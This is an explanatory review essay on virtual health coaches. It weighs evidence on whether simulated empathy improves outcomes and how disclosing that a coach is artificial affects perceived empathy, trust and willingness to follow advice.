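# Should Users Be Told That Their Health Coach Is Artificial? Disclosure, Perceived Empathy and Simulated Care

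## What is a virtual health coach, and what does it mean for one to show empathy?

A virtual health coach is a program that talks with a person repeatedly to help them change or keep up a health behaviour, such as walking more, eating differently or taking medication on time. Many of these programs also express sympathy. Suppose a user planned a twenty-minute walk on each of the last two days but took neither. The coach asks how the plan went, and the user types "I could have done better". The coach replies that missing a day or two is completely normal and offers to go over the goals together.

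A program can reply much as a kind friend might, but it produces the reply differently. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built a walking coach on WhatsApp. A classifier (a language model that sorts sentences) first identifies an "empathy opportunity", a remark that invites a sympathetic response, such as "I could have done better". The program then picks one or two types of response at random, with weights taken from an earlier survey of how health professionals replied to patients. For remarks of this kind, 15 of 38 coded responses were coaching questions, such as an offer to review goals, 7 reassured the patient that the behaviour was normal, and 7 gave praise. Finally, the program adds a description of the chosen response to the instructions for GPT-4o, the language model that writes the message.

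So the sympathy in the reply started with an entry drawn from a table. Yet when researchers asked people to try a pilot version and pretend they had missed their goals, they often found the messages warm. One wrote that the coach "truly cares about your wellbeing". This user may have been speaking figuratively or may have meant it literally. If they meant it literally, someone might have a duty to correct them, and the correction might make the coach less helpful to them. Most of the dispute over artificial coaches and simulated care is about those two possibilities.

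### From menus to language models

Some researchers define virtual coaches more broadly than others. Lete, Beristain and García-Alonso, in *Survey on virtual coaching for older adults*, define a virtual coach as an "always-attentive" personalised system that continuously monitors the user's activity and surroundings and delivers interventions. A watch that buzzes after an hour of sitting might qualify under that definition. Because showing empathy takes more than an alert, a narrower definition centred on conversation suits the question better.

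Virtual health coaches take many forms. El Kamali, Angelini and colleagues (2020) found fifty-six articles on virtual coaches for older adults, covering ordinary apps, conversational programs and robots, but few thorough evaluations of any of them. A text chatbot like the WhatsApp coach can communicate only in words, while a voice assistant can also use tone. An animated character, known as an embodied conversational agent, adds a face. The one in *Hi, My Name is Robin*, by Tunc, Nijboer and colleagues, has six expressions, including "caring" and "annoyed", to match the words on the screen. Robots add the most, since they share a room with the user and may have cameras, microphones and motion sensors.

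In the early 2000s, virtual health coaches ran on scripts. Bickmore and Picard, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, describe Laura, an animated exercise adviser that spoke aloud while the user picked replies from a menu. When a user picked "I'm not feeling so great", Laura replied, "I'm sorry to hear that." The designers chose a menu because speech recognition at the time could not handle small talk, and because a short list of replies let them write a fitting answer to each one.

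With language models, users no longer have to choose their replies from a menu. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed thirteen studies of such systems from late 2022 to April 2026. The model acted as a coach in seven studies, a recommender in four, an assistant in one and a companion in one.

*Bloom* (2025) describes an iPhone exercise app of the same name, in which a chat character called Beebo coaches the user. Beebo first asks about the user's reasons for exercising and what has got in the way before. The conversation leads to a specific plan for the week, such as a twenty-minute walk at eight in the morning on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The app sends notifications every morning and evening, and fifteen minutes after each planned activity. It also summarises each conversation for use in later ones, so Beebo can mention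 an obstacle the user described two weeks earlier. When a user misses the plan, Beebo discusses motivation and obstacles again and suggests a change, such as a simpler activity or a different time. Like the WhatsApp coach, the app chooses an approach before writing a message. One prompt selects a technique from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for change, and a second prompt writes a message to fit it.

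These systems are now in public use. Google moved its Gemini-based Health Coach out of public preview in May 2026, after feedback from more than 500,000 users (Google, 2026).

### Why designers want a relationship at all

A virtual coach could plan walks without any warmth, but Bickmore and Picard argued for a relational agent, a program designed to build a lasting social and emotional relationship with its user. They drew on psychotherapy research, which had repeatedly linked good outcomes to the working alliance between therapist and client. This alliance consists of their bond and their agreement on the goals of the work and the tasks needed to reach them. If such an alliance helps people drink less or keep taking their medication, a program that formed one might get them to exercise.

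Psychologists measure the alliance with a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, whose 36 items cover bond, task and goal separately. One item, in which the client agrees that "I understand" the helper "and she understands me", was awkward to use with a machine. Bickmore and Picard added the words "at least in the best way she can", so that people who knew computers don't really understand things could still answer honestly. The change is sensible, but it means a high score doesn't show how much the user thought the machine understood.

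All of this is feasible because people respond socially to machines that give social cues, usually without noticing. In experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which Bickmore and Picard summarise, people liked computers better when the computers flattered them, and cooperated more with a computer when told they were on its team. Twenty-odd years later, one user of the WhatsApp coach insisted that it "deserved to have a name" and gave it one, and another asked whether it got tired of repeating itself.

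### The parts of empathy

Bickmore and Picard define empathy as attending to, understanding and responding to another person's expressions of emotion. Most psychologists now divide it further, and Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, identify three components on which the literature broadly agrees. Cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, such as becoming somewhat sad when another person is sad. Motivational empathy is caring about the other person's wellbeing for its own sake and being inclined to do something about it.

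A program's best claim to real empathy is in recognition, because researchers can test it. Li and colleagues' classifier included the right category in its top three guesses 85.3% of the time. That test was lenient, with only nine categories to choose from, and the data consisted of just 202 sentences from ten patients' messages. A better classifier would score higher, but no accuracy figure can establish whether sorting a sentence correctly amounts to understanding the person who wrote it.

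A program can easily say that it shares a user's feelings, but it is much harder to believe that it does. One of the WhatsApp coach's response types shares the user's feelings, with model phrases such as "Oh no!" and "I would also if I were you". If nothing in the program feels anything, those phrases signal a state that does not exist. Bickmore and Picard took that view of the computers of their day, which could not show "true empathy" because they did not yet have the capacity for real feelings. The word "yet" leaves open the possibility that a later machine could.

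Caring is the hardest component of empathy to attribute to a virtual coach. Designers can make a coach act for the user's good. In *Bloom*, filters check Beebo's messages before they go out and rewrite any that might, for instance, encourage someone to exercise through pain. Another filter covers users who exercise out of guilt or a lack of self-worth; the coach is supposed to avoid endorsing such motives and to offer a more positive framing. A gentle reply to a missed walk is therefore partly a safety measure. People who define caring as a reliable disposition to protect someone's interests may be willing to call this a thin form of it, but those who think the outcome has to matter to the one who cares will say that the people who wrote the filters did the caring.

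Simulated empathy means words, voice or facial expressions that signal understanding and concern, whether or not the system producing them feels either. Perceived empathy is how much empathy the recipient reports finding in a message or speaker, whether human or artificial. Researchers can study perceived empathy without settling what goes on inside the machine, usually by collecting ratings. Festor and colleagues showed people pieces of relationship advice and asked how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". Similar items covered sharing emotions and being motivated to engage.

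In their first experiment, with 641 participants, advice from the language model GPT-4 averaged 4.08 for detecting emotion, compared with 3.56 for advice written by people. It also scored higher for motivation. There was no reliable difference for sharing emotion, which is perhaps the oddest of the three results, since people have emotions and it is disputed whether GPT-4 does. The researchers chose the texts of each kind that earlier readers had judged most human, so the scores are weak evidence about typical chatbot replies. They do show that readers can rate text alone as highly empathetic.

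Simulated and perceived empathy can also differ. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of their coach, one with instructions to avoid empathy, and gave all three to the same people over six weeks. A separate language model scored the conversations and rated the unempathetic version clearly lower. The thirteen users who finished the study hardly noticed the difference. Their average ratings for "empathetic" were 4.62 for that version and 4.96 for the most sympathetic one, a gap well within chance for so small a group. Some even thought the unempathetic coach was the most empathetic. In interviews, a few explained that they had wanted help with walking and hadn't been looking for empathy. The distinction matters for disclosure because telling people that a message comes from a machine can change only the empathy they perceive, not the message itself.

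### What a user might be told

Disclosure means telling users that the coach is artificial. This fact is the simplest to state and the easiest to verify, and most users of a chatbot on WhatsApp presumably know it already. But disclosure leaves out two other things a user might want to know.

Users could also be told that the coach does not feel what it expresses. One participant in the six-week study knew that the coach was a bot but admitted to holding back criticism at first, "afraid that the bot would be mad at me". Li and colleagues concluded that designers should clearly indicate that a coach is a tool and not a friend, which goes well beyond saying that it is a machine. Bickmore and Picard had already listed building agents that "pretend to care" among the ethical problems of their own field. It is also harder to be confident about what a coach feels than about whether it is a machine,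 because claims about its feelings depend on disputed components of empathy.

The other is who runs the coach, and why. A hospital, an insurer and a company that sells subscriptions could all send the same sympathetic message about a missed walk, but the company may profit from keeping the user in conversation whether or not the user walks. Bickmore and Picard warned that marketers could use agents that earn trust over time to persuade people more effectively than ordinary advertising does. Silacci and colleagues raise the issue of third-party influence again for language-model coaches. A user who knows that the coach is a machine, and is quite sure that it feels nothing, may still not know whose purposes it serves.

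### Why so many coaches are for older people

Virtual health coaches are being developed partly because the number of older people is growing. Tunc and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that the population aged 60 and over will more than double by 2050, to 2.1 billion. Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* that exercise and diet can prevent or delay some of the illnesses of later life, and that many older people want to keep living at home. A coach in the home might also reach people who live far from any clinic. Hata (2026) notes in *Examining Engagement and Motivation in a Conversational Robotic Exercise Coach* that motivation to exercise often declines with age, while an ageing population strains the capacity of physical therapists and coaches.

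Some older people want a health coach to show empathy. When Tunc and colleagues asked five older adults in the Netherlands (mean age 68) to design their own coach, the group gave the highest importance to showing empathy and understanding, and suggested phrases like "I understand what you mean". Five volunteers who were comfortable with video calls cannot represent older people in general. A sixth quit after seeing the design booklet, finding it childish and disrespectful, so a special, simpler disclosure notice for older users might also offend some of them.

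Palmier and colleagues found that deception and social isolation were among the most frequently cited concerns in twenty-five publications on the ethics of coaching systems. They also stress how much older adults differ from one another in health and in what they want. Research on language-model coaches has barely begun to reflect that variety. The participants in the thirteen studies that Silacci and colleagues reviewed were mostly healthy, digitally engaged adults, and the oldest person to complete the six weeks with the WhatsApp coach was 32.

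## Does simulated empathy make a health coach work better?

Designers usually defend simulated care by saying that it helps people. If a sympathetic reply to a missed walk gets someone walking again, they have a reason to write it, even if nothing in the program feels sympathy. It is hard to tell whether the sympathy helps, because a virtual coach also sets goals, sends reminders and asks about progress, and any of these could explain its success. Coaches do seem to work overall. Li and colleagues cite a review of nineteen trials in which chatbots from before the era of language models added an average of 735 steps a day. But to measure the effect of empathy, researchers need to compare two versions of a coach that differ only in empathy, and few have built them.

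### Laura with and without the warmth

In the early 2000s, Timothy Bickmore compared two versions of Laura, the exercise adviser he had developed. His study, FitTrack, followed 101 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for 30 days. Everyone set goals, charted their activity and received daily web pages about walking. One group did only that. A second group also talked with Laura every day about their progress and obstacles. A third group had the same talks with a Laura that also made small talk, expressed empathy, discussed how the two were getting on, and used gestures that signalled liking.

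*It's just like you talk to a friend*, by Bickmore, Caruso and colleagues, reports that the added behaviour strengthened the bond between user and coach. The group with the warm Laura scored higher than the group with the plain one on the bond items of the Working Alliance Inventory, both after a week and at the end of the month. The one-week result is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, so the later result is firmer. Activity did not differ significantly between these two groups, though together they increased their active days more than the group without Laura. FitTrack therefore supported Bickmore's hope that warmth would build an alliance, but not his hope that the alliance would get people moving.

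Bickmore's team then tested Laura with 21 patients of a geriatric clinic in Boston, whose average age was 74. Most were African American women, most had low reading literacy, and eight had never used a computer. All of them received a pedometer. Eleven also received leaflets about walking, and the other ten had Laura on a touch-screen computer at home for two months. In Laura's group, average daily steps rose by about 411 with each week of the study, compared with 84 in the leaflet group. If Laura made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand (p = .004).

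*Acceptance and Usability of a Relational Agent Interface by Urban Older Adults*, by Bickmore, Caruso and Clough-Gorr, reports how users in this same trial felt about Laura. The eight users whose data the researchers analysed rated their trust in her at 6.4 out of 7 and their relationship with her at 6.8 on a scale from "stranger" to "close friend". One said that "sometimes you forget and think she's a real person", although the researchers had introduced Laura as a cartoon character and the program periodically reminded users that she was one. Despite these ratings, users went from between four and five conversations with Laura in the first week to about two a week by the end.

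The trial can't show that friendship with Laura made people walk more, because the leaflet group had no coach of any kind. Laura's group also negotiated a new walking goal at each conversation, saw a graph of their progress and were expected to report to a device at home. One woman valued the reminder because "I don't have anybody who will tell me what to do", and a program without simulated empathy might have served her as well.

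Laura's company also did not have the emotional benefits that the researchers had predicted. The two groups did not differ significantly in life satisfaction or loneliness at the end. Loneliness fell significantly in the leaflet group, but not in Laura's. Bickmore and his co-authors suggest that walking may have brought the leaflet group into company, but admit that they don't know why the people who walked more saw no such benefit. Most participants lived with family and the groups were tiny, so these results are poor evidence that Laura kept anyone lonely, and they provide no evidence that she helped.

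The simulated empathy was also limited. Laura could express regret that a user felt unwell, but the reply menu often gave the user no way to explain what was wrong. The program kept setting one participant a target of 10,000 steps, which she could not walk, and she concluded that Laura didn't understand her condition. A lower target would have seemed more sympathetic to her.

Bickmore and colleagues still thought that an interface without relational behaviour would do worse. They again cited research on human helpers, but acknowledged that only a direct comparison could show whether the same was true of machines. The FitTrack study had made such a comparison and found no advantage in exercise from relational behaviour.

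Later trials with older people were larger but did not isolate empathy either. The review *Coaching Through Technology* includes one by Bickmore's group that compared a virtual coach with usual care in 263 sedentary older adults. Another trial, by King and colleagues (2020), compared a virtual adviser with human advisers in 245 midlife and older Latino adults. A follow-up analysis, *Acculturation is associated with 12-month adherence to combined MVPA and sedentary behavior*, reports that 94.3% of them supplied walking data a year later. According to *The Role of Environmental Factors in Technology-Assisted Physical Activity Intervention Studies*, the virtual adviser's users increased their walking at least as much as the human advisers' clients did. This could mean that simulated empathy is a good substitute for real empathy, or that empathy of either kind matters less to walking than a regular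 appointment does.

### A gentler coach and a pushier one

In *A virtual coach with more or less empathy*, Chauvin, Clavel and colleagues (2023) varied the coach's manner but kept its subject the same. They recruited 48 French adults aged 50 or over (average age 64) who felt they were not active enough. Each had a single session with one of three programs. Two featured Jean, an animated athletic man of 60. The empathic Jean rephrased users' answers, asked permission before moving on and looked sorry when an answer expressed fear. The directive Jean smiled more broadly, replaced the requests for permission with phrases like "here we go", and gave users only positively worded answers to choose from. The third program was a website with the same information.

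Users rated the two versions of Jean similarly. On a questionnaire designed to rate empathy in medical consultations, the empathic version averaged 3.88 out of 5 and the directive version 3.70. The directive version scored slightly higher on benevolence, but neither difference was significant.

According to the paper's abstract, the empathic Jean significantly raised people's confidence that they could overcome obstacles to exercise. Confidence in that group did rise significantly from its earlier level, by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it also rose by 0.40 points with the directive Jean and by 0.23 with the website. The empathic group did not gain significantly more than the directive group, so the result does not show that empathy made the difference. Physical activity a month later also rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between the two Jeans. The empathic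 Jean did better than the website on intrinsic motivation, the wish to exercise for its own sake, but that comparison was also between a talking character and a page of text.

The study had sixteen people in each group and one conversation per person, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that their two versions were too alike. Later researchers have sometimes interpreted the result more favorably. Li and colleagues, for instance, cite it as a case in which users perceived the gentler agent as more empathetic.

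### Inside the WhatsApp study

Li and colleagues' own study comes closer to isolating empathy. All three versions of their WhatsApp coach run on a modern language model, GPT-4o, and ask the same questions: how the last two days went, whether the user did the planned activity and how it felt. One version is instructed not to be empathetic. The standard version is instructed to express empathy, but not told how. The most empathetic version has the same instructions as the standard one, plus the module that chooses a type of response from the table of health professionals' replies.

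The module works as follows when a user writes "I could have done better".

1. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the sentence along with the paragraph around it and names up to three of the nine categories. Suppose it names two, implied self-criticism and an implied bad feeling.
2. Each category has its own list of how often professionals gave each type of reply. The program adds the two lists together. For this pair, a coaching question then has about a one in three chance of selection, praise one in five, reassurance that the behaviour is normal one in six, and an expression of understanding one in seven.
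3. The program draws from the combined list at random. It draws two types of reply here, because the classifier named more than one category. With a single category it would draw one.
4. Suppose the draw produces reassurance and a coaching question. The program copies the definitions of both, with sample phrases, into GPT-4o's instructions, and GPT-4o writes the message.

That draw gives the user the reassuring reply about missing a day or two, but another might have given them praise and an expression of understanding.

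Every participant used all three versions, each for two separate weeks, so the researchers could compare each person's responses across versions. Participants talked with the coach every 48 hours, then reported their recent steps and rated three things from 1 to 5: their intention to follow the advice, their confidence that they could, and the usefulness of the recommendation.

Of 106 people who filled in the first survey, 33 began the study. Sixteen dropped out before they had tried all three versions, three filled in the forms too inconsistently to use, and the researchers excluded one because of a faulty set-up. That left thirteen, ten women and three men, whose average results were these:

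| | No empathy | Standard | Most empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow advice | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

The most empathetic version came last on all three ratings, which its designers did not expect, but none of the differences is significant.

Li and colleagues found more encouraging results in how the ratings changed over time. Intention (p = .031) and confidence (p = .047) each rose 0.011 points a day faster with the most empathetic version than with the unempathetic one. Over six weeks, that would add up to almost half a point on the five-point scale. But nobody used one version for six weeks, and neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for testing four outcomes. The order of the versions also makes the results harder to interpret, because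 the three groups started at different points but followed the same cycle. Every unempathetic week, except at the start, therefore came straight after a week with the most empathetic coach. Users may have missed the warmth or still been benefiting from it, and the design can't separate either effect from the effect of the version itself.

The drop-outs are equally weak evidence for the same conclusion. Of the eighteen people who did not complete the six weeks, nine had last talked to the unempathetic version, six to the standard one and three to the most empathetic. If the versions were equally off-putting, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four.

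The researchers also had a language model score the warmth of each conversation, and warmer conversations tended to go with higher ratings of usefulness. The correlation was modest (0.25), and the influence could run in either direction. Someone who has had a good week gives the coach more to respond warmly to, and may also think better of its advice.

Li and colleagues conclude from these results that empathy works on people without their noticing. They explain this with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which cues such as a warm tone can sway people who aren't paying attention to them. That may be right, but we would also expect the same figures if empathy had little or no effect and a few of many comparisons came out favourably by luck. With thirteen people, a simple paired comparison has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is large, roughly 0.8 standard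 deviations. The margins of error on the step counts were around 700 steps either way, so the study could not rule out an effect of empathy nearly as large as the 735 steps that earlier reviewers attributed to entire chatbots.

The researchers recruited partly among computer science students, so the sample's youth also matters. Chauvin and colleagues cite evidence that older adults are more sensitive than younger ones to the emotional expressions of animated characters, but a text chatbot has no face to show such expressions. These results don't show how a 75-year-old would respond to a sympathetic voice at home.

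The interviews are more useful than the averages because they suggest how an average might hide different reactions to the empathetic coach. One participant said that the coach seemed to be listening, which made them more receptive to its suggestions. Another enjoyed it on ordinary days but found its reflective questions overwhelming when stressed. Steps rose over the six weeks whichever version people used, and some participants put this down to accountability. One felt "pressured to do something" because the coach would ask again.

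### Liking, adherence and health

*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments with 4,525 participants. Each experiment compared a health chatbot that had been made more socially skilled, most often by adding empathetic replies, with a less skilled version. The reviewers reported the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

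Users rated socially skilled chatbots more highly (an effect of 0.45), and the chatbots left them in a better psychological state, for instance less distressed (0.49). The effect on use, which covered people's intention to use the chatbot and how much they confided in it, was 0.11 and not significant. The effect on health outcomes was 0.18, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.50, so it could be anywhere from slightly harmful to moderately beneficial.

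The health figure is even less informative than its interval suggests, because it comes from only three studies. When Qin and colleagues removed one of them, the effect rose to 0.44, and when they removed another, it vanished. One of those two studies personalised its persuasive messages and the other added small talk and had the chatbot talk about itself, so neither was testing empathy. Many of the "health outcomes" in this literature are also intentions, such as intending to cook a recommended recipe. Results also differ between studies. In one study the reviewers describe, people who received empathetic replies later reported less intense chronic pain. In another, a chatbot with several counselling skills, including reflective listening, did no better than a plainer one at motivating smokers to quit.

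Qin and colleagues searched for work published up to the end of 2023, and rated only one of the 25 experiments as having a low risk of bias. The participants' average age was about 30. The psychological benefit was smaller in more recent studies, perhaps because friendly chatbots are no longer a novelty.

The best evidence on whether warmth keeps its appeal comes from a much larger trial, though it tested a general chatbot rather than a health coach. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set the model's friendliness at five levels by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it. The friendliest version joked, expressed emotions and showed an interest in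 the relationship, while the least friendly was colder and more formal than the ordinary model.

People rated the friendlier versions about 7 points more engaging on a 100-point scale and about 5 points more likeable, but no more helpful (a difference of 0.22 points, with an interval from about −2 to 2). The advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. A moderate level of friendliness was the most appealing.

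The trial offers only a hint about adherence. Users of the friendlier versions scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, a measure that combines acting on the model's advice with wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Getting users to act on advice might be the whole purpose of a coach, but wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions could be a warning sign, particularly as the same users also felt sadder when conversations ended. Such attachment is a bigger worry with older people who live alone.

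After four weeks, the friendlier versions had an estimated effect of zero on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing), with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Unlike the null results from samples of 13 and 48 people, this one rules out all but a very small average effect over that period. Kirk and colleagues did not measure exercise, diet or medication use, so a friendly coach might still change those behaviours.

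Researchers have not yet adopted that design for health coaches. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, a 2026 review of language-model programs for heart and metabolic conditions, covers nineteen studies with human participants or evaluators. Six assessed empathy or social support, four assessed behaviour, and three used an objective indicator of health. Studies of medication use have better records to draw on. In one trial described in *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence*, pharmacy claims confirmed that a chatbot's users took their statins more reliably than patients under usual care. But usual care involves no chatbot, so this comparison has the same gap as the one between Laura and the leaflets.

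No one appears to have published a large trial that varies only a health coach's empathy and then measures steps walked or pills taken. Such a trial would need a very large sample. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pooled trials in adolescents and young adults, reports that chatbots had an effect of 0.11 standard deviations on health behaviour, but this is the effect of the whole program, including reminders and goals. If empathy were responsible for all of it, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups for a good chance of detecting the difference, and four times as many if empathy were responsible for only half. Kirk and colleagues' trial was almost as large as the smaller of these two trials would need to be, so a trial of that size is feasible.

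## What happens to trust and perceived empathy when people learn that the speaker is a machine?

The people who tried Laura, Jean and the WhatsApp coach had good reason to know that they were talking to a program. To measure how that knowledge affects perceived empathy, researchers also need people who don't have it. So they take one message, tell some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, and measure the difference in ratings, which is the label effect.

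In most of these experiments, people find the same words less empathetic when they believe a machine produced them, though the difference is usually small. Language models also tend to write more sympathetic messages than people do, so their messages can still be rated more empathetic than human ones when both are labelled truthfully.

### Separating the words from the label

Plenty of evidence shows that people like the way language models express sympathy. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews that compared AI replies with human ones. In the first, all 19 effect sizes favoured the AI, by about half a standard deviation on average. In the second, which covered replies to patients, 13 of the 15 studies favoured the AI, and raters did not know which replies came from an AI (Howick, 2025, *AI is beating doctors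 at empathy*). Blind ratings like these measure the quality of the wording and can't show what happens when a reader learns the source.

Comparing truthfully labelled messages doesn't isolate the effect of the label. If readers prefer a message marked as a doctor's to one marked as an AI's, the doctor may have written a better message, or the readers may distrust the AI label. To separate these explanations, researchers show each human or AI message to some readers labelled as human and to others labelled as AI, so half the labels are false.

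Much of the later research starts from *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024). Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Each reply was labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by either source when the labels were truthful, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). The researchers' university, USC, points out that the human writers had no training, so an experienced nurse or coach might have done better.

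The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, who used relationship advice from people and from GPT-4. Readers rated how satisfied they would be with the advice on a scale from 1 to 5, with these average results:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Averaged across the two labels, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 and people's advice 3.58, a 0.44-point advantage for GPT-4's wording. Averaged across the two kinds of text, the AI label lowered scores by 0.17 points. With honest labels, readers would see only the human text labelled human (3.64) and the GPT-4 text labelled AI (3.91). GPT-4's advice would therefore still score 0.27 points higher, which is its 0.44-point wording advantage minus the 0.17 points lost to the label.

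That subtraction works for any table of this kind, so a comparison with truthful labels is hard to interpret by itself. A gap of 0.27 could mean that the AI wrote slightly better and the label had no effect, or that the AI wrote far better and the label removed most of its lead.

The label's negative effect in this experiment did not meet the researchers' strict significance threshold of .01 (p = .038). Many participants had also paid little attention to the label, and the researchers excluded nearly a third because they could not correctly recall their instructions afterwards. A second experiment repeated the label on every page beside an icon of a person or a robot. There, the AI label significantly lowered both satisfaction, by 0.31 points, and ratings of whether the author seemed to share the advice recipient's emotions, by 0.33 points. People may therefore react more to a prominent notice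 than to one they read once and forget, although the two experiments also had different participants. The advantage of GPT-4's wording was also larger in the second experiment, so its lead in satisfaction under truthful labels hardly changed.

### Which kinds of empathy lose most

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants in total. People described emotional situations from their own lives and received replies that AI had written, though the researchers labelled some as human-written. This design isolates the effect of the label, but it cannot compare human writing with AI writing.

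People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The label had these effects for short and long replies, for different delays and for several language models.

The loss came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them, and was smaller for replies that showed understanding. This suggests that disclosure would do less harm to a virtual coach's message such as "You had planned to walk at eight, and the morning got away from you" than to "I'm so sorry, I know how disappointing that feels". Unlike the second message, the first makes no claim about the speaker's feelings and only has to summarise accurately what the user wrote.

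Festor and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. In their second experiment, the AI label significantly lowered ratings for shared emotion but not for motivation to help, which is closer to caring. They measured each component with one question, which is cruder than the several questions Rubin's team used, and their readers judged advice to someone else.

Some of Rubin's participants suspected, without prompting from the researchers, that AI had helped to write a reply labelled as human, and they reported less empathy and support. The suspicion may have caused this, but a reply that felt hollow could also have made them suspect a machine. The direction of influence is also unclear in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, in which mental health clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice no better than chance, yet rated advice more highly when they believed an expert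 had written it. They may have attributed advice to experts because they thought it was good.

### Choosing a person, then preferring the machine's reply

In most experiments, researchers decide who receives a reply from AI. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose. In the first of their four studies, 152 people imagined painful events, such as arriving at their parents' house hoping to tell their father how much they cared about him, and learning that he had died in his sleep. After each event, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source.

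They chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, and students chose it 58% and 62% of the time in the next two. In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives instead of imagining events, and said whether they wanted a human or an AI to respond to each. They knew they would later receive two of the replies, and they chose a human 58% of the time.

Yet people rated the AI's replies higher in every study. The gap was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 points in the third, where the human replies had been selected for quality and trained crisis responders had written some of them. When the replies addressed people's own problems, the gap was 0.26 points. Every label was truthful, so the AI's wording must have more than offset any lowering of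 ratings by its label.

Wenger and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but it may simply reflect that people choose a deck before seeing the reply and can only go by what they expect. They may also want something the ratings don't measure, such as having another person know what happened to them. The AI replies had no reliable lead over the good human replies on two other questions, about feeling connected to the responder and whether the reply felt authentic.

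The ratings may also be biased in the AI's favor, since people rated only the replies they had asked for. Someone who picks the AI for a particular problem may already think it suits that problem. The preference for humans was also mild. About a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time.

Still, people may prefer a human even when an AI is more convenient. Festor and colleagues report that participants in Rubin's research were willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply, even though an AI could have replied immediately. In their review of this research, *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) also conclude that people still prefer human empathy when they have to wait for it. Constant availability is one of the main attractions of a virtual coach, but for some users it won't make up for the absence of a person.

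### Patients' messages and medical advice

A health coach needs people to trust its advice as well as appreciate its sympathy. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Respondents read exchanges in which a patient asked about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 had written the others, which doctors had checked and minimally edited. Each reply carried a note attributing it to a human or to AI, or no note, regardless of who had written it.

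Respondents were more satisfied with the AI's replies than with doctors' replies, by 0.30 points out of 5, and felt more cared for by them, by 0.43 points. A note saying that AI wrote the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a note saying that a human wrote it, and by 0.09 points compared with no note. Even so, 78% of responses to messages with the AI note indicated satisfaction, compared with 82% for the human note and 81% for no note. If we subtract the 0.13-point reduction from the 0.30-point advantage of the AI's wording, an AI reply labelled as AI would score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a doctor's reply labelled as human.

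The researchers expected people to mind AI more when the subject was serious, but found no significant difference between the possible cancer case and the refill case. Satisfaction was about the same with the human note as with no note, perhaps because people assume their doctor has written to them unless they learn otherwise.

In a follow-up survey, 893 respondents ranked five ways of disclosing the AI's role. The most popular, with a third of first choices, described the message as written by the doctor "with the support of automated tools". This wording presents the doctor as the author, so it would be false for a virtual coach that writes to users without a doctor's involvement.

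In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) asked whether people would act on the advice, which Cavalier and colleagues did not. They showed people online exchanges about smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia, and attributed identical answers to a doctor, an AI chatbot or a doctor working with AI. In the first study, with 1,050 participants, the chatbot label lowered perceived empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and perceived reliability by 0.28. Effects were similar in the second study, with 1,230 people chosen to represent the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. These participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

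People rated advice labeled as coming from a doctor working with AI about as low as advice labeled as coming from the chatbot alone, so health services that plan to reassure patients by mentioning human supervision may find that it doesn't work.

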